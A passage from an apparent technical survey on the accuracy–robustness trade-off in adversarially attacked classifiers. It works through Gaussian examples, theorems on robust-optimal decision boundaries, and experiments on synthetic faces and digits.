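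$$f^*(x)=\mathrm{sign}(\mu^\top x).$$

The sum $\mu^\top x$ has mean $y\|\mu\|_2^2$ and standard deviation $\|\mu\|_2$, so the standard accuracy is $\Phi(\|\mu\|_2)$.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) finds the robust-optimal rule by matching a simple attack with a simple classifier. The attacker picks one vector $z$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ and subtracts $yz$ from every input. This moves each class towards the other and leaves two Gaussian classes with means $\pm(\mu-z)$. The Bayes-optimal accuracy on the shifted classes, $\Phi(\|\mu-z\|_2)$, is a ceiling on robust accuracy, as it was with the shifted weak features of the Tsipras distribution. The lowest ceiling comes from $z^*$, the allowed $z$ closest to $\mu$ in Euclidean distance.

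The matching classifier uses the weights $w=\mu-z^*$. An attacker can lower its margin $y\,w^\top x$ by at most the largest value of $w^\top z$ over the allowed perturbations. Since $z^*$ is the allowed point closest to $\mu$, no allowed $z$ reaches further in the direction of $w$, so the simple shift is already the worst attack on this classifier. Its robust accuracy equals the ceiling, and no classifier of any kind can beat it:

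$$f_\varepsilon(x)=\mathrm{sign}\big((\mu-z^*)^\top x\big),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f_\varepsilon)=\Phi(\|\mu-z^*\|_2).$$

If the budget is large enough for $z^*$ to equal $\mu$, the attacker can make the two classes identical, and no classifier does better than random guessing.

The norm enters only through $z^*$. For an $\ell_2$ attacker, $z^*$ points straight along $\mu$, so $\mu-z^*$ is a shorter vector in the same direction. The robust-optimal and Bayes-optimal rules coincide at every budget below $\|\mu\|_2$, and there is no population trade-off. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change each feature separately by up to $\varepsilon$, so the weights become

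$$w_i=\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0).$$

The robust-optimal rule drops every feature whose mean is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value and reduces the weight of the others, which statisticians call soft-thresholding. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) note in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that this agrees with the finding of Tsipras and colleagues that a robust classifier has to ignore the weak features.

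### One distribution under several attacks

Suppose there are 101 features, where the first has a mean of 2 and each of the other hundred has a mean of 0.2. Then $\|\mu\|_2^2=4+100\times0.04=8$, and the Bayes-optimal rule reaches a standard accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt8)$, or 99.8%. A rule that uses only the first feature reaches $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%.

Let an $\ell_\infty$ attacker have a budget of 0.2. The attack lowers the margin of the Bayes-optimal rule by 0.2 times the sum of its weights, which is $0.2\times22=4.4$, so its robust accuracy is

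$$\Phi\Big(\frac{8-4.4}{\sqrt8}\Big)\approx89.8\%.$$

Soft-thresholding at 0.2 removes all hundred weak features, so the robust-optimal rule uses only the first feature. This rule has 97.7% standard accuracy and 96.4% robust accuracy. Compared with the Bayes-optimal rule, its standard accuracy is about 2 points lower and its robust accuracy is 6.6 points higher.

The table repeats the calculation for other attacks on the same data.

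| Attack | Accuracy of the Bayes-optimal rule | Accuracy of the first feature alone | Highest accuracy possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| $\ell_2$, budget 0.2 | 99.6% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| $\ell_2$, budget 2.01 | 79.3% | 49.6% | 79.3% |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 0.1 | 98.0% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 0.2 | 89.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 0.4 | 38.9% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

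The $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 2.01 can make every change that the $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can make, and many others, because changing 101 features by 0.2 each gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $0.2\sqrt{101}\approx2.01$. These extra options lower the best possible robust accuracy from 96.4% to 79.3%. They also remove the trade-off, because the Bayes-optimal rule is now the best defence, so robust accuracy can be low even without a trade-off.

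The rows also show that a sum of non-robust features can be robust. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can erase any one of the weak features, so each is non-robust. A classifier that ignores all of them loses 2 points of standard accuracy. The rule that uses them is still robust-optimal against this attack, because erasing all hundred at once would take a budget of 2. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can erase them all together. Reliance on non-robust features therefore doesn't cause a trade-off just because the attacker can erase each one separately.

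Bhagoji and colleagues trace the trade-off to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the shape of the data. If the norm matches the shape of the noise, one classifier is optimal at every budget. The $\ell_2$ norm causes no trade-off in the example only because the clouds are round. Suppose instead that two equally informative features have means 2 and 0.2 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.2, the Bayes-optimal rule has 99.8% standard and 92.0% robust accuracy, while the robust-optimal rule has 98.9% and 97.2%. The Bayes-optimal rule gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first, while the robust-optimal rule gives it only 1.6 times the weight.

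An $\ell_\infty$ attack does not always produce a trade-off either. With a hundred features that all have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1, a budget of 0.2 reduces every weight from 0.3 to 0.1 and leaves the direction unchanged. The same rule therefore has the highest standard accuracy, 99.9%, and the highest robust accuracy, 84.1%. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, give the exact condition for having no trade-off when the classes are balanced and have any shared covariance. When the features are independent, all non-zero means must have the same absolute value, at least $\varepsilon$. They call this symmetry "unimaginable to hold in practice" and conclude that there is normally some trade-off.

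Correlated features make the condition harder to meet, because a feature can be useful even if it is unrelated to the label on its own. Suppose the first of two features has mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, the second has mean 0 in both, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The Bayes-optimal rule uses the second feature to cancel part of the noise in the first, which raises standard accuracy from 84.1% to 95.2%. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can exploit this reliance on the second feature. The robust-optimal rule relies on it a little less, but the trade-off is very small, with standard accuracy falling from 95.2% to 94.9% and robust accuracy rising from 85.7% to 86.1%.

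### Unequal class frequencies

If one class is more common than the other, even a single feature produces a trade-off. With only one feature all the usual norms agree, so the choice of norm can't be responsible. Let the means be $\pm1$ with unit variance, and let the positive class make up a share $\pi$ of the data. A classifier then needs only a threshold $t$ above which it answers $+1$. Dobriban and colleagues show that the robust-optimal threshold is

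$$t_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

which is again the Bayes-optimal threshold for classes whose means have moved towards each other by $\varepsilon$. For equal frequencies the logarithm is zero, so the threshold stays at 0 for every budget below 1. For $\pi=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$ it moves.

| | Bayes-optimal rule | Robust-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.69 | −0.92 |
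| Standard error | 11.2% | 11.6% |
| Robust error | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Standard error in the common class | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Standard error in the rare class | 37.9% | 47.0% |

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives a condition that explains why the threshold moves down. At a robust-optimal threshold $t$, the density of the common class at $t+\varepsilon$ must equal the density of the rare class at $t-\varepsilon$, each weighted by its class's frequency. Lowering the threshold slightly protects common-class inputs that lie $\varepsilon$ above it and exposes rare-class inputs that lie $\varepsilon$ below it. At the Bayes-optimal threshold, the weighted densities are 0.113 and 0.080, so lowering it protects more inputs than it exposes. The resulting robust-optimal rule misclassifies nearly half of the rare class's unaltered inputs. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, the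 threshold falls without limit and the rule ends up answering $+1$ to everything.

The table also shows that the attack raises the lowest possible error by 3.9 points, from a standard error of 11.2% to a robust error of 15.1%. The choice between the two rules changes robust error by only about 0.4 points.

Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for round Gaussian classes and $\ell_2$ attacks, any classifier has a linear counterpart that is at least as good in both standard and robust accuracy. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when extended by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. In the example, the thresholds between −0.92 and −0.69 therefore give the best available combinations of the two accuracies, and even a deep network with unlimited data could not improve on them.

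Class imbalance can raise the standard error of the robust-optimal rule, an effect that Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues call "surprising". Imbalance normally makes classification easier, since guessing the common class is right more often, and the Bayes-optimal error is highest when the classes are balanced. With means $\pm1$ and $\varepsilon=0.6$, the robust-optimal rule's standard error is 15.9% for balanced classes, rises to 17.1% at a 70 to 30 split, and falls to 9.6% at 90 to 10. The Bayes-optimal error falls from 15.9% to 13.9% between the balanced and 70 to 30 splits, so the gap between the two rules grows from zero to 3.2 points. In this example, the rise occurs for any $\varepsilon$ above half the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the means. Balancing the classes can therefore reduce the trade-off in some problems, although for these Gaussians it lowers the robust-optimal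 rule's standard error only when the imbalance is moderate, since very unbalanced classes also have low errors.

### Existence and uniqueness of the robust-optimal classifier

The Gaussian calculations give an explicit robust-optimal classifier. For other distributions it isn't obvious that one exists, because robust error might approach a lower limit that no classifier reaches. Bhagoji and colleagues rule this out for two equally common classes and a broad range of attacks. Awasthi and colleagues prove existence for norm-bounded attacks. The extended version of their paper corrects two errors in the original theorem statements and covers every norm. They also show that at least one robust-optimal classifier has no thin regions, meaning that each input lies in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ whose points all receive the same label. A thinner region would not help, because the attacker could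 push every input out of it.

With three classes, this requirement can make the robust-optimal rule change abruptly. Let three equally common classes have means −2, 0 and 2 and unit variance. The Bayes-optimal rule puts its thresholds at −1 and 1 and has a standard accuracy of 78.8%. A formula by Dobriban and colleagues gives the most robust rule that assigns at most one interval to each class. Up to a budget of about 0.41, this rule is identical to the Bayes-optimal rule, so there is no trade-off. Above that, the most robust rule never predicts the middle class and has a single threshold at 0, which lowers standard accuracy by more than 13 points, to 65.2%. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, this change raises robust accuracy from 58.9% to 62.2%. The change is abrupt because once the middle interval is narrower than $2\varepsilon$, an attack can push any point out of it, so keeping the interval adds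 nothing to the middle class's robust accuracy and only lowers that of the other classes.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives an example in which classifiers with the lowest possible robust error differ in standard accuracy. The input lies between −1 and 1. The label is $-1$ within a quarter of the origin, where the density is 1/5, and $+1$ elsewhere, where the density is 3/5. The Bayes-optimal rule makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but its robust error at $\varepsilon=1/8$ is 20% because the classes touch. Always answering $+1$ gives a standard error and a robust error of 10%, and no rule has a lower robust error. Answering $-1$ within 1/8 of the origin leaves the robust error at 10% but halves the standard error to 5%. The labels in that region don't affect robust error, since the attacker can move every negative input out of it, so training for robust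 accuracy alone doesn't favor the correct labels there. Comparing the Bayes-optimal rule with the constant rule would therefore overestimate the trade-off by a factor of two.

The Gaussian examples offer no comparable choice between substantially different robust-optimal rules. For distributions with densities, the robust-optimal rule is unique (apart from regions like the one in the last example) exactly when some maximally damaging attack leaves almost no altered inputs for which the two labels are equally probable. After the Gaussian shift, the labels are equally probable only on the boundary, which has probability zero, so the condition holds as long as the attacker cannot make the classes identical.

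### How far apart the two boundaries can lie

For the Gaussian classes, one can calculate exactly how far apart the two boundaries lie. For two classes in general, there is the bound by Morris and colleagues, which is of order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth and of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ be the densities of the positive and negative class, each multiplied by the frequency of its class. The Bayes-optimal boundary is where the two are equal. The theorem makes three assumptions, all of which only need to hold within bounded regions:

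- The densities are continuous, at least one of them is positive at every point, and near the boundary neither changes faster than some fixed rate.
- On each side of the boundary, the difference between $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. One label must become clearly more probable as one moves away.
- The boundary has no infinitely sharp spikes. Corners are allowed, as on a cube, and mathematicians call such a boundary Lipschitz.

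The theorem limits the greatest distance, within a bounded region, from a point that either classifier labels $+1$ to the nearest point that the other labels $+1$. The constants depend on the densities, the norm, the dimension and that region, but not on $\varepsilon$. The attacker may use any norm, and for norms such as $\ell_\infty$ the definition of "smooth" admits some shapes with flat sides and corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(n+2)}$ in $n$ dimensions. With $n=3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that expression is 0.9985, which hardly restricts the boundary.

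The proof asks what would happen if the robust-optimal region reached too far into territory where the negative class is more probable. Suppose it extends a distance $D$ past the Bayes-optimal boundary. Now relabel a ball of radius $r+\varepsilon$ around the far end as $-1$. Negative inputs within $r$ of the ball's centre become safe, because everything within $\varepsilon$ of them now has the right label. Positive inputs within $r+2\varepsilon$ of the centre may become vulnerable. The change lowers robust error if

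$$\rho_0>\rho_1\Big(1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^n\approx\rho_1\Big(1+\frac{2n\varepsilon}{r}\Big)$$

throughout the ball, apart from a correction of order $\varepsilon$ for the variation of $\rho_1$. The factor in brackets accounts for the larger volume of the outer ball. By the second assumption, $\rho_0-\rho_1$ is at least some constant times $D$ there, so the change helps whenever $D$ is large compared with $n\varepsilon/r$. But no change can improve a robust-optimal classifier, so $D$ can be at most of order $n\varepsilon/r$.

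The bound on $D$ depends on how large a ball fits. Next to a smooth boundary, the radius $r$ can stay fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so $D$ is at most of order $n\varepsilon$. Near a corner, the general argument uses a ball with radius proportional to $D$, so $D^2$ is at most of order $n\varepsilon$, and $D$ is at most of order $\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$.

Morris and colleagues argue that neither rate can improve in general. Their calculation for a right-angled corner in the plane shows where the square root comes from. Rounding off the corner at scale $r$ raises standard error by order $r^3$, but it also shortens the boundary, which lowers robust error by order $\varepsilon r$. The two effects balance when $r$ is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

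They prove the same rates, with high probability, for a robust classifier fit to a finite sample. Their proof requires a sample size that grows like $\varepsilon^{-Cn}$, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3, which is far larger than any image dataset. With $C=2$, $n=10$ features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it would require about $10^{20}$ examples, ignoring constants.

### From boundary distance to standard accuracy

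The theorem measures distances, and a small shift of the boundary costs less accuracy than one might expect. Moving the boundary changes the label of the inputs in between, and the additional standard error is

$$\int_{\text{between}}|\rho_1(x)-\rho_0(x)|\,dx.$$

The integrand is zero on the Bayes-optimal boundary, because the two labels are equally probable there and choosing either gives the same probability of error. If the densities are smooth, the integrand is at most $Lt$ at a distance $t$ from the boundary, for some constant $L$. Moving a piece of the boundary by $s$ therefore increases the error by at most $\int_0^s Lt\,dt=Ls^2/2$ per unit of its area. If $s$ is of order $\varepsilon$, the increase is of order $\varepsilon^2$.

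In the example with unequal frequencies, $L$ is about 0.152 and the threshold moves by 0.231, so the estimated increase in standard error is 0.41 percentage points. The actual increase is 0.36 points. When $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.25 to 0.025, the increase shrinks by a factor of about 150, to 0.0024 points. If the boundary has corners and all of it moves by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the same reasoning gives an increase of order $\varepsilon$. In the right-angled example, only the corner moves that far, and the increase is of order $\varepsilon^{1.5}$.

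For balanced Gaussian classes and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that the loss of standard accuracy is of order $\varepsilon^2$ when the budget is small enough. The robust-optimal boundary tilts away from the Bayes-optimal one by an angle roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the accuracy depends on the cosine of that angle, which changes only with its square. When the features are independent with unit variance and non-zero means, the loss is governed by

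$$C_\mu\,\varepsilon^2,\qquad C_\mu=n-\frac{\|\mu\|_1^2}{\|\mu\|_2^2},$$

where $\|\mu\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute means. $C_\mu$ is zero when all the means have the same absolute value and approaches $n-1$ when one of them is far larger than all the others together. In the example with 101 features it is 40.5. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the theorem puts the loss between 0.035 and 0.32 percentage points, and the exact figure is 0.11.

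They conclude that the loss can be negligible in many applications, so most of the drop in accuracy after adversarial training must come from elsewhere. This would be a strong argument that the learner or the sample is the cause, but it requires $\varepsilon$ to be small compared with a scale that depends on the dimension. A budget that looks tiny for a single pixel may not meet that condition.

### Small budgets in many dimensions

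Tsipras and colleagues' attack changes each feature by only 0.06 when there are 10,000 weak features, and by less when there are more, yet the loss of standard accuracy stays at about five percentage points. This result seems at first to conflict with a loss of order $\varepsilon^2$.

The theorem of Morris and colleagues does not cover the two-valued first feature of their distribution, but a smooth version of the construction shows that this isn't the main explanation. It extends the Gaussian example to $d$ weak features, each with mean $2/\sqrt d$, and sets the $\ell_\infty$ budget to $\varepsilon=2/\sqrt d$. The earlier example is the case $d=100$. For every $d$, $\|\mu\|_2^2$ is 8 and soft-thresholding removes all the weak features, so standard accuracy is 99.8% for the Bayes-optimal rule and 97.7% for the robust-optimal one. With a million weak features, the budget is only 0.002, but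 the robust-optimal rule still loses about 2 points of standard accuracy. All the densities are smooth and the Bayes-optimal boundary is flat.

This does not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens when $\varepsilon$ shrinks on a fixed distribution. Here the dimension grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Morris and colleagues give a constant for smooth boundaries that contains a factor of the dimension $n$, even with the relevant properties of the densities held fixed. With $n = d$ and $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, a bound of order $n\varepsilon$ grows like $\sqrt d$ and restricts nothing. The Gaussian formula shows this more precisely. For large $d$, $C_\mu$ is about $d/2$, so $C_\mu\varepsilon^2$ stays near 2 instead of vanishing.

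A dimension-free constant would not remove the trade-off either, because the theorem measures distance in the attacker's norm. Suppose there are 100 weak features, and an input on the robust-optimal boundary, where the first feature is 0, has weak features equal to their averages for the positive class. Its $\ell_\infty$ distance from the Bayes-optimal boundary is 0.18, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Its straight-line distance is 1.41, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Two boundaries can be close in $\ell_\infty$ distance and still have a substantial share of the data between them, because small changes to every feature add up to a large straight-line distance.

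The two-valued feature makes the original result starker, because a classifier that uses only that feature loses no accuracy under attack. The strong Gaussian feature always has some inputs near zero that an attacker can push across. The accuracy of a rule that uses only this feature falls from 97.7% to 94.5% under an attack with a budget of 0.4, which is twice the mean of the weak features, as in the attack of Tsipras and colleagues. At the same budget, the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal rule falls to 38.9%.

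## Synthetic faces whose optimal classifier is known

Gaussian data are easy to analyse but look nothing like photographs. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for photographs, so nobody can check whether a network trained on them is less robust than it had to be. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by sampling images of faces and digits from distributions with a known formula. They calculated the Bayes-optimal classifier for these distributions and trained ordinary classifiers on the same kind of images.

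They used a model called a mixture of factor analysers. One factor analyser is a Gaussian that spreads widely in a few directions and only slightly in all the others:

$$x=\mu+Az+\eta,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The term $Az$ moves the image along a flat sheet through $\mu$. The sheet has 10 dimensions for faces and 6 for digits, and the noise $\eta$ moves the image slightly off it. A mixture combines many sheets to approximate a curved surface. Richardson and Weiss used 25 sheets for each class of digits and, for faces, one for every thousand training images.

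The faces came from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". For each of 12 attributes, Richardson and Weiss fitted one mixture to the photographs that had it and another to those that didn't. They also fitted mixtures to three pairs of MNIST digits. They then sampled new images from each pair of mixtures to make 15 two-class datasets. The samples are somewhat blurry but recognisable and varied. When the two classes are equally common, the Bayes-optimal rule picks the class with the higher density at the image. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every dataset.

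Each dataset has two versions. In the symmetric version, the off-sheet noise has the same standard deviation, $\sigma=0.01$, in every component of both classes. In the asymmetric version, each class has an extra "outlier" component, a round Gaussian with $\sigma=0.5$ centred near the average image.

### Equal noise and a robust optimal classifier

The simplest of the three theorems covers two round Gaussians with equal covariance, for which the optimal boundary lies halfway between the means. The second theorem extends this to factor analysers. For one component, the log-density is

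$$\log p(x)=-\min_z\Big[\frac{\|x-\mu-Az\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\|z\|_2^2}{2}\Big]-\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{A^\top A}{\sigma^2}\Big)+c,$$

where $c$ is the same for all components with the same $\sigma$. The theorem assumes that every $A$ has the same singular values, meaning that all sheets are equally wide, so the determinants cancel when one compares two classes. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the first term in the bracket dominates. It is proportional to the squared distance from the image to the sheet, so the optimal rule chooses the class with the nearest sheet.

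Let $d$ be the smallest distance between sheets of different classes. Almost every image lies very close to its own sheet and therefore at least about $d$ from every sheet of the other class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes each of these distances by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, so $\|\delta\|_2$ must be at least $d/2$ to make the wrong sheet the nearest one. For mixtures, the proof also assumes that one component clearly accounts for each image and that a perturbation smaller than $d/2$ doesn't change which component does.

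Richardson and Weiss built the symmetric datasets with equal noise, which makes the optimal classifier robust, but they didn't equalise the widths of the sheets, so the theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold. The formula suggests that any difference in width hardly matters. At $\sigma=0.01$, squared distances have a weight of $1/(2\sigma^2)=5{,}000$. If one class's sheets were twice as wide in all ten directions, the determinant term would change by about 6.9, which is equivalent to changing a squared distance by 0.0014.

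The number of pixels doesn't appear in the theorem. Richardson and Weiss illustrate this with a toy dataset in which each class consists of noisy copies of a single face photograph made of 49,152 numbers. Noise with $\sigma=0.01$ in each number would have a total length of about 2.2, but only about 0.01 would lie along the line between the two photographs. Only that part affects the optimal classifier, and fooling it takes large, visible changes to the face.

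This independence from dimension holds for $\ell_2$ attacks. A classifier that withstands every perturbation of $\ell_2$ size 3 is guaranteed to withstand $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to size $3/\sqrt{49{,}152}\approx0.0135$, or about 3.5 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. This bound shrinks as the number of pixels grows, so the choice of attack matters here as it did for the Gaussian classes.

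### Unequal noise and a fragile optimal classifier

The third theorem concerns distributions in which one class has almost no variance in some direction but the other class varies in it. Moving an image of the first class slightly in that direction makes it extremely improbable under the first class but barely changes its probability under the second. This flips the optimal label, so almost every image of the first class lies close to the decision boundary. For mixtures, the theorem requires every component of one class to have a counterpart in the other class that differs from it in this way. Richardson and Weiss also prove a version for discrete features, so the effect does not depend on the distributions being Gaussian. If a feature almost always has one value in the first class, and the second class gives every combination of values some probability, changing that feature by one step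 flips the optimal label.

To see how much accuracy a robust classifier would lose on such data, suppose that two classes differ only in one direction, where both have mean zero but the standard deviations are 0.01 and 1. The Bayes-optimal rule assigns an input to the narrow class if it lies within 0.03 of the centre. Its standard accuracy is 98.7%, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push every narrow-class input out of the band, which leaves a robust accuracy of 44.8%. Widening the band to 0.13 raises robust accuracy to 90.8% and lowers standard accuracy to 94.8%. This trade-off of nearly four points exists in the population itself, because some wide-class inputs fall inside the wider band.

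The loss almost disappears if the classes differ in the same way in a hundred directions. Narrow-class inputs then lie about 0.1 from the centre and wide-class inputs about 10. The Bayes-optimal boundary is 0.30 from the centre, so an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can make this rule misclassify almost the whole narrow class. But a rule with its boundary at 5 makes fewer than one error in a million, even against an attacker with a budget of 1. Strictly speaking, there is still a trade-off, because the exact Bayes-optimal rule is fragile, but its advantage in standard accuracy is too small to measure.

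The asymmetric images resemble the case with a hundred directions. A digit image has 784 numbers, so a sample from an outlier component lies about $0.5\sqrt{784}=14$ away from its centre, and at least about that far from every digit sheet. Yet a mean perturbation of only 0.5 fools the optimal classifier for 0 against 6, because the outlier components have a higher density than the digit components just off the sheets. A classifier could choose the nearest digit sheet in this region and use the outlier components only much farther out. It would be far more robust and lose almost no standard accuracy. The asymmetric datasets therefore show that the optimal classifier can be fragile, but not that every accurate classifier must be. Tsipras and colleagues proved that stronger claim for their distribution.

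### Networks trained on the symmetric images

Richardson and Weiss measured robustness by giving the attacker an unlimited budget and averaging the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbations that changed a correct prediction. For faces, the altered images were almost indistinguishable from the originals when this average was below 1.5, and looked clearly different when it was around 3.

For male versus female faces, the average perturbation needed to fool the optimal classifier was 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. The theory predicts about 3.1 for the symmetric version, which is half the average distance of 6.2 between an image and the nearest sheet of the other class.

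Richardson and Weiss then trained convolutional networks, the standard type of network for images, on the symmetric datasets. For comparison, they also trained two kinds of support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM, the kind that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, has a flat boundary. An RBF SVM can have a curved boundary because it adds up weighted similarities between the image $x$ and training images $x_i$, each of the form $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x_i\|_2^2)$. The table gives the mean perturbation that fooled each classifier.

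| Symmetric dataset | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On all 15 datasets the network was highly accurate but easier to fool than the optimal classifier, though the gap was much smaller for digits than for faces. Scarce data is probably not the cause, because the researchers generated up to a million new images during training and found no significant improvement in robustness. Wider and deeper networks did not help either, but the researchers tested only a modest range of sizes, from 4 to 32 filters in the first layer and 10 to 20 layers.

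The network and the optimal rule disagree where there are almost no data, as do the two boundaries on the line segment. The off-sheet noise is so small that sampled images give little direct evidence about the region the attacker uses, no matter how many there are.

Richardson and Weiss also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. TRADES has a parameter that sets the weight of robustness relative to accuracy. Only one of the settings they tried produced a robust network, and it was significantly less accurate than either the optimal classifier or the RBF SVM. The Bayes-optimal classifier is both accurate and robust on this distribution, so the loss of accuracy comes from the learner, not from a tradeoff inherent in the distribution.

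### From synthetic faces to photographs

Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on real photographs, using five CelebA attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The classifiers ranked in the same order, and the RBF SVM was again the hardest to fool. They take this as a sign that suboptimal training also explains much of the fragility of networks on real images.

The most serious gap in this inference is that the researchers imposed the symmetry themselves. A mixture fitted to real photographs may have noise levels that differ between pixels and components, but they set every level to 0.01. They did test whether the synthetic faces resemble real ones, and networks trained on the symmetric faces were on average only 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real photographs. This indicates that the synthetic images preserve most of what separates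 the classes, but it gives little information about the faint off-sheet variation, which the theorems show to be decisive.

Sampling from the fitted mixtures also made the classes almost perfectly distinguishable. The synthetic data therefore lack both properties that the Tsipras distribution needs for its trade-off: classes that overlap after a small perturbation, and a robust feature that sometimes doesn't match the label. Real photographs may have either property. The networks in the same test classified them with accuracies between 86% and 98%. Some of the errors may come from poor learning, but others may occur because the photographs are ambiguous (whether makeup is "heavy" is partly a matter of opinion). Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that real data may contain asymmetries, in which case different models could have different balances of accuracy and robustness.

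The RBF SVMs were also less accurate than the networks, by an average of 7% on the CIFAR-10 pairs. This difference would be expected if robustness reduced accuracy on real images, but it may have another cause, since Richardson and Weiss note that they searched only minimally for good SVM settings. The synthetic faces show that such a difference can arise even when robustness does not require lower accuracy. The optimal classifier there was both robust and nearly perfect, yet the RBF SVMs averaged 95.0% and the networks 99.7%.

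The SVM results also depend on the strength of the attacks. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed, if only by replacing it with one that the classifier assigns to the other class. But the attack's search failed on 22% of the synthetic eyeglasses images, which the RBF SVM still classified correctly, and on more than a quarter of the real eyeglasses photographs. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score. Richardson and Weiss chose the highest $\gamma$ that kept accuracy high, which makes each similarity term a narrow bump, so the gradient may be a poor guide to the nearest point across the boundary. They repeated some experiments with a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner and found similar perturbation sizes, but that attack also follows gradients.

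A successful attack proves that a small perturbation exists, but a failed or inefficient attack may have missed one. The figures for the networks are therefore reliable evidence of fragility, since a better attack could only lower them, but the figures for the RBF SVMs are less certain evidence of robustness. The evidence that the optimal classifier is robust includes the theorem and the measured distances between sheets as well as attacks. The main finding, that networks fail on data with a robust optimal classifier, does not depend on the SVM results. Those results support the further claim that a standard learner can find a robust rule from the same images.

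### A model class that is too simple

A learner with plenty of data can still fail because it cannot represent any classifier that is both accurate and robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example in which each of $n$ features equals the label $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5.

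A linear rule that adds up the features is very accurate when $n$ is large. With 22,500 features, the sum has a mean of $450y$ and a standard deviation of 150, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. (The paper gives the mean of each feature as $0.01y$, but it is $0.02y$. This mistake does not affect the attack.) The attacker can shift the sum by 11,250, which is easily enough to reverse its sign. A linear rule that uses a single feature withstands the attack but is right only 51% of the time. Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear rule stays above a fixed positive level, however many features there are.

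Rounding each feature to $-1$ or $+1$ before adding them undoes the attack completely and keeps accuracy at 99.87%. This rounding rule is Bayes-optimal, so the distribution has no population-level trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Among linear rules, however, using more features makes a rule both more accurate and easier to attack, and infinite data would not change this.

In Nakkiran's second construction, the input is $n$ random bits and one extra number. The label is a complicated function $g$ of the bits, and the extra number is $\varepsilon$ when the label is 1 and 0 when the label is 0. Reading the extra number gives perfect standard accuracy. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$ from the bits. Nakkiran chooses a $g$ for which any computation that does noticeably better than guessing takes exponential time. A robust and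 perfectly accurate classifier therefore exists mathematically, but nobody could run it on large inputs. He considers such an extreme $g$ unlikely in nature and suggests a more realistic version, in which the function is hard only for neural networks of a certain size.

The linear SVMs fit the first construction well. They were 100% accurate on all 15 symmetric datasets but were the easiest classifiers to fool. Richardson and Weiss attribute this vulnerability to the optimal boundary being curved. The convolutional networks' vulnerability is harder to explain this way. The optimal rule needs only about a dozen weighted sums for each sheet, some squaring and a comparison, so a moderately large network should be able to approximate it. The network was also easy to fool on the toy dataset with two noisy faces, where the optimal boundary is flat.

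### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

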